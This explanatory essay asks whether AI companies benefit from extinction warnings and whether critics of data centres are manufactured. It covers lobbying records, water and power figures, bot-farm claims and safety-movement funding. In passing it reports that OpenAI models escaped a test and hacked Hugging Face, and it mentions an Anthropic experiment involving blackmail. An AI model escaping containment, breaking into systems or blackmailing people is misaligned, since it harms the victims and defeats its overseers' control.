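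Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. If campaigners win a ban on using it against protesters, the ban implies that the software works, and its makers can sell it more easily to employers. A company can benefit from criti-hype without planning it, because its critics spread the claim that the technology works.

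The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks large companies want more regulation. In 2023, he said some of them were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). The fear would lead to licensing that large companies can afford but volunteer projects can't. This is an example of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests.

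| Version | What companies gain | What should happen if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Weaker rules on present harms | People who hear about extinction care less about present harms |
| Marketing | Customers and investors | Warnings make AI seem more capable and valuable |
| Criti-hype | Free publicity from critics | Critics rely on companies' claims about their products |
| Regulatory capture | Protection from smaller rivals | Large companies support strict, costly rules |

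Someone who accepts all four versions can explain almost anything a company does. They can interpret support for a licensing law as an attempt to crush rivals, and opposition to it as a sign that the company's warnings were only a distraction. The versions are therefore worth testing separately.

### Concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then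 rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans and was partly meant to replicate the other two. Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in June. In June, participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

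One result fits the distraction version. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In June, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. The June experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, while each participant in May rated only one statement of each kind.

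*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from this research that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants read a few headlines once, and they could give every risk the highest rating, whereas a legislator who has time for one hearing must choose a subject. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the risks, which does force a choice, but their article bases its conclusion on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show how the warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

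### What lawmakers did

Lawmakers did hear about extinction. The sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote a book on AI hype with Bender, told KQED that Senator Chuck Schumer asked guests at a forum in late 2023 for their "probability of doom". But this was the eighth of nine forums. Leach studied six other Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and one on election deepfakes. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. This gave companies influence over what senators learned, but they could have used that influence to play down any kind of harm.

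In Europe, the AI Act became law in 2024 with rules on present uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The Commission's main proposal to loosen it came in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and the Commission justified it mostly as a way to make Europe more competitive. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, early drafts of the Act focused on the speculative danger of mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners turned lawmakers' attention to the harm that emotion-reading software was already doing.

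American states also passed laws on present harms while alarm about extinction was growing. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that by September 2026 California had a new chatbot law, named after a teenager who took his life after consulting ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had negotiated over its terms. That summer, New York's legislature had unanimously passed its own bill to protect children from chatbots. Warnings of extinction did not prevent states from acting, though states might have acted sooner without them.

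An industry could still prefer critics who talk about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction had not led to sustained public campaigning, whereas concern rose when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, companies would rather face protests about extinction than about unemployment, and so have a motive to steer criticism toward extinction. However, the research dates from November 2025, before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. His warning reached far more people than most advertising campaigns.

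### Whether the warnings sell AI

Hoes and Gilardi's results partly support the marketing version, since people who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. But a customer who thinks a product could end civilization may not want to buy it. OpenAI's advertising, which Leach quotes, instead compares using its model to "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence".

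Warnings of extinction may attract investors, because a technology that could overpower governments could presumably also make money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why investment and warnings rose together. ChatGPT impressed people, which attracted investors and also made more researchers worry about where the technology was heading. Showing that the warnings themselves brought in money would require comparing investors who had heard them with investors who had not.

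Other dangerous industries have not used warnings of catastrophe as marketing. Kayser-Bril notes that nuclear companies always played down the risk of a catastrophe, and treats the AI companies' behaviour as a "radically new" trick. That behaviour is at least as easy to explain if some of the companies' leaders believe their own warnings.

Criti-hype was a stronger objection when warnings about AI rested mainly on what companies said their future products would do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Critics can cite that incident without relying on hype. Arguing from the hack to human extinction does require forecasts, and some of those come from AI companies, but critics can use these forecasts against the companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s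 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's view that AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027, and argues that Anthropic's proposed law is therefore much too weak. Hashim repeats a company's claim about its technology, as Vinsel's theory predicts, but uses it to support stricter regulation.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's record on binding rules

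In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. This is what Ng's version predicts. His testimony fits the distraction version less well. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied by talking about jobs. If he had wanted to use extinction to distract the senators from unemployment, he would probably have talked about extinction instead.

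In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the same subcommittee that AI might soon help people make biological weapons, and asked for mandatory testing. Neither request carried much risk in 2023, because Congress was not close to passing such a law. The European Union was close to passing one, and American companies were asking it to exempt their general-purpose models from the strictest rules, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*.

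In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes and allowed the state to sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After getting some of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

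OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the distraction version. The bill dealt with catastrophes and would have done nothing about biased hiring software or deepfakes. If warnings of catastrophe were meant to distract from such harms, OpenAI should have welcomed the bill. The company's opposition fits Ng's version more easily. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened large companies and spared most of their smaller rivals, which is the opposite of what a company seeking protection from competition would want.

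In 2025, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large AI companies to disclose their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it and OpenAI opposed it. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. OpenAI proposed on LinkedIn that companies monitor their most advanced models for serious incidents during training and testing, and better protect those models against hackers throughout development.

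The next month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before supported such a federal requirement.

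This could be a sincere response to a frightening summer, or damage control by a company whose models had just carried out a break-in and whose president was a major donor to a super PAC opposed to strict AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would also benefit the companies by overriding state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53. It is less useful for crushing start-ups. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the requirements depend on a developer's size and that one sponsor called the targets a "handful of companies".

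Anthropic had the better record of the two until October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

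Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were.

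An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained proposals the company had been urging federal and state lawmakers to adopt since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's, and suspects Anthropic was protecting itself from a government that had already singled it out.

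Anthropic was clearly trying to limit what regulators could do to it. But if the distraction version were right, the bill would be strict about catastrophes and remove rules on present harms. This draft restricted the government's power over catastrophes and left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Both companies' records look more like ordinary lobbying, in which a company accepts rules it finds tolerable and resists those that could stop a product or lead to a large lawsuit.

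### People who do not work for AI companies

People who take the risk seriously reply that the idea is older than the companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might eventually take control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the claim that Elon Musk's warnings are a sales tactic by noting that he gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before anyone made that accusation. The idea's age shows only that the companies did not invent it, since a company can still benefit from promoting an old idea.

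Many of its best-known supporters also have no product to sell. Luccioni and LaCroix call AI companies' chief executives, chief scientists and major investors the "primary proponents" of catastrophic risk. That leaves out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field. In 2023, Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. In October 2026, Transformer quoted Bengio advising people who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies, which is not advice those companies would want to promote.

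Some employees have resigned from AI companies, including Jacob Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic to issue his warning. People who leave such companies often give up a great deal of money. This is good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, since someone who has spent years among colleagues who expect a catastrophe may come to expect one too. The resignations also show that the warnings can embarrass the companies and deprive them of employees. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* mentions agreements that suggest OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of every kind of harm, which a company would not do if it hoped to spread warnings of extinction.

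None of this rules out amplification, since the battery company can still buy advertisements for the clips of the man with the video channel, even though he is sincere and independent. But there is no comparable evidence that an AI company has secretly paid to spread fears of extinction. In the documented cases, the industry's political network paid for attacks on the people who hold those fears.

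### Whether extinction is a weak claim

A weak claim is one that an industry can refute quickly. No company can quickly refute the claim that AI may cause human extinction, because the claim concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A company could only show that a particular story is false or that a particular model is harmless. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible, and another said the most pressing risk was unethical companies, not evil machines.

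Critics who call the warnings a distraction have usually already decided that the danger is unreal or remote. Kayser-Bril says executives rely more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls extinction a "wishful worry", the historian David Brock's term for a problem that would be nice to have compared with the agonies of the present. If these critics are right, senators are wasting the time they spend on extinction, and it makes sense to ask who benefits. But if the battery could destroy a city, the legislators were right to set up their commission, even if the company president who warned them also hoped to sell more batteries. The companies' motives don't show whether the danger is real.

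The reply has the same problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both the short-term and long-term risks of AI. That is a good question if both are real, but someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will not want a regulator to spend even a small share of its budget on it.

Warnings of extinction can also hurt the industry, depending on what people demand in response. A voluntary promise to study the danger costs companies little, while a halt to the development of more powerful models would cost them more than almost any rule on bias or copyright. Kayser-Bril notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then did not observe it. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed the call.

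### Evidence of a plan

The public record shows that AI executives have warned of human extinction, that the warnings brought them attention, and that they advised governments on the rules for their own products. Their companies also resisted some binding rules. The claim that the executives gave the warnings to weaken regulation is inferred from who benefits, which is the lowest of the four grades of proof. No known AI company document is comparable to the memos in which Philip Morris's staff discussed how to make campaigners look extreme.

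Kayser-Bril comes close to conceding this. After describing the cigarette executives' meeting in 1953, he writes that "perhaps" the heads of AI companies agreed on their strategy at a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but that they more likely saw the power of the story and "pushed ahead". Without a meeting, the theory requires only that executives noticed a frightening message was getting them invited to speak. That is believable, and they could still have meant every word. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman published the line that Blumenthal later read to him. He probably believed it then, but that does not show what he hoped to gain from senators eight years later.

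## Data centre protests and the charge that AI's critics are manufactured

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, often evaporate water to keep cool. Anyone with a calculator can check a claim about how much they use, which makes such claims easier to refute than forecasts of human extinction. Some critics have published water figures that were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Some of the industry's allies say the critics are fake, and blame Chinese bots or a few billionaires for the opposition to AI.

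### Three claims about water

The best-known mistake is in *Empire of AI*, a bestselling 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao. She wrote that a proposed Google data centre in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. Andy Masley questioned the figure. He runs a Washington organisation for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. Hao (2025) and a Chilean collaborator then found that a government document had labelled the town's water use in litres instead of cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the town had appeared to use a thousandth of the water it really did. Hao publicly acknowledged the error and thanked Masley (WIRED, 2025).

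With the unit corrected, the data centre uses about as much water as all the town's residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, put it much lower, at 0.22 times the city's use and 3% of the municipal system that supplies it. The remaining gap must come from other assumptions. Hao wrote about what the data centre "could" require, and a maximum will be higher than an estimate of normal use.

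Another popular claim is that asking a chatbot a question uses a bottle of water. Bateman and Masley (2026), in *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, cast doubt on this, and rough arithmetic supports them. An average data centre uses about 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, so a question would have to use 0.28 kilowatt-hours to consume a half-litre bottle, enough to run a 1,000-watt microwave oven for 17 minutes.

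In a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Masley recalled critics objecting that a chatbot question took as much energy as ten Google searches. Google once estimated that a search used 0.3 watt-hours, so ten would use 3 watt-hours and about 5 millilitres of water. On the critics' own figure, a bottle of water would cover about 90 questions. It would cover fewer if the water used by power stations were counted, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more than a chatbot answering one question.

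A third kind of claim may be accurate but sounds worse than it is. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI wants our water* reports that cooling the computers that trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took roughly 700,000 litres of water. Masley estimates that the average American's way of life consumes about 1,600 litres (422 gallons) of fresh water a day, so training GPT-3 took about as much water as one American consumes in 14 months. Newer models are much larger, but even a thousand times as much water would equal only what about 1,200 Americans consume in a year.

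In *The AI water issue is fake*, Willison quotes Masley's figures for national water use. American data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the 132 billion gallons the country consumed daily. Most of the data centres' share served the ordinary internet, not AI.

### The local complaints that survive

National percentages can mislead too. A data centre that consumed a million gallons a day would add less than 0.001% to American water consumption, but it would double the water use of a town that already used a million gallons a day. Even on Masley's figures, the Cerrillos project would have added more than a fifth to the city's water use in a country suffering from drought. In 2024, a Chilean court told Google to reconsider the project's effect on the local aquifer, taking climate change into account, and Google said it would redesign the site to use air cooling.

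The complaints about electricity are stronger. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, pays power stations to be available in a future year and sets the price by auction. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that the auction for 2027/2028 reached its price cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day and still fell short of PJM's reliability target. A household that needs two kilowatts when demand peaks would pay about $243 a year if its supplier passed on the whole cost. People who live near a data centre have good reason to ask how much of this is due to data centres, though the price alone does not show it.

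In August 2026, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data centre construction there. He said proposed projects would need five times as much power as the state could supply. Developers often propose more than they build, so much of that demand may never appear. Abbott still told regulators to protect residents from the cost of new infrastructure, and said his rules had stopped about 1,800 projects. By then, local authorities around the country had passed more than 500 moratoriums.

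### Where the bad figures came from

There is no evidence that anyone steered critics towards the false water figures. Hao traced hers to a mislabelled government document, and nothing suggests that someone altered it or gave it to her as a trap. The mistake also stood for about six months after the book came out, whereas a company that had planted it would probably have exposed it while reviewers were still reading the book.

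*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, by Andrew Ng, comes closest to a charge of steering. Ng wrote that a British group had tested messages meant to alarm people about AI, and that environmental concerns worked better than extinction. He expected a flood of such messages. But Ng was accusing AI's opponents of choosing arguments that people would believe, whereas an industry that steered its critics would want arguments it could refute. Testing a message is also different from supplying a false number, and Ng named nobody who had supplied one.

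Readers can still come to judge the critics' whole case by one weak claim, even without any help from the industry. Hao's comparison took up one sentence in a book about how AI companies behave. Masley had read only parts of the book when he called it "wildly misleading", and a reader who saw only his title might conclude that the rest was equally unreliable. Similarly, "The AI water issue is fake" is a fair summary of the national figures, but someone in a dry town could take it as a claim about a nearby project. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* rejects only the specific claim, arguing that the industry has done "some reproachable things" but that wasting water is not one of them.

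Masley was right to correct the figures about bottles of water, and a campaign against data centres is better off without them. The correction does not address concerns about electricity bills.

### The Chinese accounts on X

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had been posting "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy. X named no accounts and did not say how many people had seen the posts. Axios ran the news under a much stronger headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, though the article said that opposition to data centres was "very real". TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* claimed in its headline that the posts had gone to thousands of followers.

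Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the accounts by searching the university's data on accounts suspended by X for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to The Next Web, he found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 of the accounts. None of the posts had attracted any engagement, and Linvill said that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers."

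Linvill searched for one hashtag and found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so some of the accounts he missed may have done better. X could settle this by publishing figures for those accounts, but it had not done so when The Next Web reported the check. Many of the posts were accurate, since they linked to local news about PJM's auction. Others carried AI-generated cartoons of data centre owners getting rich while families opened their electricity bills.

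Some of the posts X displayed had already appeared in OpenAI's June report on the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, and Linvill said the two were "very, very clearly connected". Anyone who treated the two announcements as separate discoveries would therefore have counted one failed campaign twice.

X's announcement received 3.2 million views, apparently giving the posts a far larger audience than the bot farm had. The announcement amplified weak criticism, because a cartoon from a Chinese bot is easier to dismiss than a Texan's complaint about an electricity bill. This does not show that X meant to discredit such complaints. Platforms ought to disclose foreign influence campaigns, and X called the debate legitimate. But X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI companies that depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he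 had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them.

The accounts could hardly have caused the opposition. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March. When Fox News asked Abbott whether China was behind the concerns, he said he had been listening to Texans.

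### Warnings about foreign propaganda

Some members of Congress had begun blaming China before X made its announcement. In June, Republican leaders of a House committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Neville Roy Singham, an American technology millionaire living in Shanghai. Cotton alleged that Singham's network of left-wing nonprofits had spent years attacking American AI infrastructure and that the Chinese government was its "ultimate paymaster". He complained that nobody in the network had faced charges as an unregistered foreign agent. His allegation differs from the one about bots because the people in those nonprofits are real and may believe what they say, whoever pays them.

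In September, President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. Two days later, according to *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026), the Justice Department issued a notice that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations, had to notify the government or risk prosecution. The notice did not mention AI protests. Klippenstein inferred from the timing that it was aimed at them, but this is circumstantial evidence, and nothing he reports connects the notice to X's 200 accounts.

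Even so, someone planning to speak against a data centre could reasonably have found the notice frightening. China may well want the United States to build fewer data centres, and a farmer who lives beside a proposed site may want the same. American law does not ordinarily treat people as agents of a foreign government just because they want the same thing, but the farmer might not know that without asking a lawyer.

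Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported that by November AI industry groups had spent months lobbying for companies and federal law enforcement to share more information about American citizens with each other. The groups also wanted the government to classify the industry as "critical infrastructure". Companies had a legitimate reason to want help with threats, since someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April, but the same powers could be used to watch people who only attend meetings.

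### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed American billionaires for the public's distrust of AI, which he argued a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the charge to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with the risk of extinction. Weiss-Blatt calculated that a few donors linked to effective altruism had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce that risk. The donors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud.

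Sacks is right that the money is concentrated, but the $1 billion paid for research as well as publicity. As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways, including what their newspapers may print, that the comparison shows very little about the effect of donations.

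Sacks's theory also fits poorly with what Americans disliked about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worried mostly about cheating, bias and jobs, while the billionaires worried about extinction. Five months later, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, said extinction was still at the bottom of the public's concerns in its research. If the donors had paid for propaganda, it had not persuaded the public to share their main concern. The man who did most to refute exaggerated claims about water also runs an effective altruism organisation, which would be odd if the movement were secretly behind the protests against data centres.

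### Who pays for AI safety campaigns

Safety groups do pay people to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored YouTube videos. One received 1.6 million views and an episode of the science programme SciShow received 1.8 million, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship for experienced creators required that 60% of their output over eight weeks be about AI's effects on society.

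This money can buy attention without agreement. Hank Green, whose programme ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The money may also reward the more alarming version of a story. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows that his video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper. It then got 10 million views. YouTube's audience had steered him towards the more lurid claim without any help from industry.

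Some groups also use local names for national campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that organisations based in Washington and San Francisco run Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promotes a poll they commissioned in favour of a state bill. Voters would learn little from the name about who was behind the poll.

The political money is less transparent. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action, a dark-money group that favours AI regulation, had passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs. Its only publicly disclosed donor, Anthropic, gave $20 million on condition that the group did not use it to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from undisclosed donors. Six people also gave to the super PACs directly under their own names, including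 Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, named all its donors, although it also funded Build American AI, which does not disclose its own. The safety side still hid the sources of more of its election money than its opponents did. Public First Action said it did not comment on donors. Nobody outside the group can rule out that its donors include people who would profit from rules on Anthropic's rivals. The secrecy is also awkward to defend because the group calls for openness from AI companies. It makes someone like Sacks harder to answer, even though it doesn't make the campaign's arguments false.

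### Humans First

The charge of fakery is partly right about Humans First, a group that began holding public meetings about AI in 2026. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article on a conservative website, says two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group without advertising where they worked. The center had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's philanthropy. An organiser confirmed part of this to Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, saying that the center had "incubated" Humans First before the group became independent.

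Professional campaigners set up Humans First, so it is not grassroots in the usual sense, and it would have been wiser to say so on its website. But more than fifty people came to its meeting in a Manhattan church, including an engineering student worried about entry-level jobs and a therapist whose patients were consulting chatbots, and nothing suggests that anyone paid them to raise these concerns. The Dossier also calls the group a "censorship vehicle" for the left. That does not follow from its founders' employment, and one co-founder, Joe Allen, had been a correspondent on Steve Bannon's programme and voted for Trump.

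Some people accused Humans First of plotting to cripple the AI industry, while people on the left suspected it of serving that industry. Both groups could point to money from the Center for AI Safety. Spitfire News recalled critics who had called the center a "smokescreen" for large AI companies, a version of the distraction charge, which the center disputed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The same argument broke out over Jacob Coxon, the 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt", but argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that its members had helped him plan the publicity.

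If Goertzel is right, Coxon's story is weaker evidence than it first seemed. An engineer who becomes worried after seeing a company's work tells the public more about that work than one who expected a catastrophe before he arrived. That would not make the resignation a stunt. Coxon left two months before he was due to receive his shares, and people with sincere warnings also ask friends for help with publicity.

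Coxon's critics also had to answer Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Questions about who had helped Coxon write his posts did not address Hubinger's statement.

Much of the reaction concerned the movement more than the warning. Johnston found accounts that called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting the movement as the enemy. Johnston conceded that many well-funded groups were trying to spread fears about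 AI and deserved scepticism, but he thought their accusers, many of whom had ties to the industry, deserved it too.

### False accusations of planting

An accusation of fakery can hurt critics even when it is false. Abbott could easily dismiss the question about China because few people think the governor of Texas works for China. A woman who speaks at a council meeting lacks that protection and cannot prove that nobody paid her. Trying to prove it takes time away from discussing her electricity bill. Officials may come to distrust her whole side, as in Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model. They may also discount emails from residents because some of the senders could be bots.

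Critics can do similar damage to one another. Suppose the battery engineer says publicly that the company invented the man with the video channel, and he shows reporters ten years of his posts about dreams. The engineer has now made a weak claim of her own, which the company can refute without discussing her tests. Some of the man's followers own batteries that overheated, and they will be less willing to help her.

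Such mistakes are likely because real plants are probably rare. In a hypothetical movement, 10 of every 1,000 foolish-sounding newcomers are plants, and members correctly identify 8 of them. If members also wrongly suspect one in ten of the sincere newcomers, they will accuse 99 innocent people along with the 8 plants. Innocent people will outnumber plants among the accused whenever plants are scarce and the signs are ambiguous.

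An opponent can also create the suspicion deliberately. In 1964, the FBI forged a report to make William Albertson, an official of the American Communist Party, look like an informer. The party expelled him, without the FBI having to recruit him or make him say anything foolish.

No comparable forgery is known in the dispute over AI, but AI's critics already face suspicion. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that safety groups felt Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon were trying to intimidate them with accusations about their motives. The groups also face doubts from people who share some of their aims. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Washington Post that safety advocates were not trying to help AI companies, but that many risked being "too cozy" with them. In the same article, Merve Hickok, who campaigns for fairness in AI, said that money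 on both sides had polarized the field and distracted policymakers from civil rights.

John Doomer, a ridiculous critic of AI, was apparently an industry creation, which makes such suspicions more reasonable. But people may use his case to avoid answering anyone they find inconvenient. At parties, when Masley began questioning claims about AI's energy use, people asked why he was defending the industry and took him for a "tech bro". Hao could have dismissed him in the same way, but she checked the government document and found that he was right about the number.

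## What experiments and elections show about whether it works

No known experiment has tested the whole tactic by having a company secretly promote a foolish critic and measuring the effect on a proposed rule. But psychologists have tested parts of it on volunteers, and American politicians have tried something similar on voters by spending money to help the opponent they thought they could beat.

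### A weak argument alone

In 2011, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman of Brown University published five experiments in which weak evidence for a prediction made people believe the prediction less. In one, participants read that a bill offered buyers of hybrid and electric cars a $250 tax credit. They then estimated how likely such cars were to make up at least a fifth of American cars by 2025. According to Brown University (2011), their estimates were lower than those of people who had read nothing about the credit. Yet other people, who considered the credit separately, rated it as a reason to expect more of these cars.

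The effect also appeared when people could bet on the outcome. About a month before the 2010 midterm elections, 98 people chose either a guaranteed $10 or a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) reports that those who had just read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado were less likely to take the bet. The Republicans went on to win the House.

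Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman think people concentrate on the cause in front of them and forget the others. Someone who has just read about a small tax credit may not think about the price of petrol. According to their abstract, reprinted in the online discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, their second experiment ruled out another explanation, that participants took weak evidence as a sign that nothing stronger existed. A commenter there suggested that such a small credit may itself be evidence that Congress did not care much about electric cars, in which case a lower estimate would be sensible.

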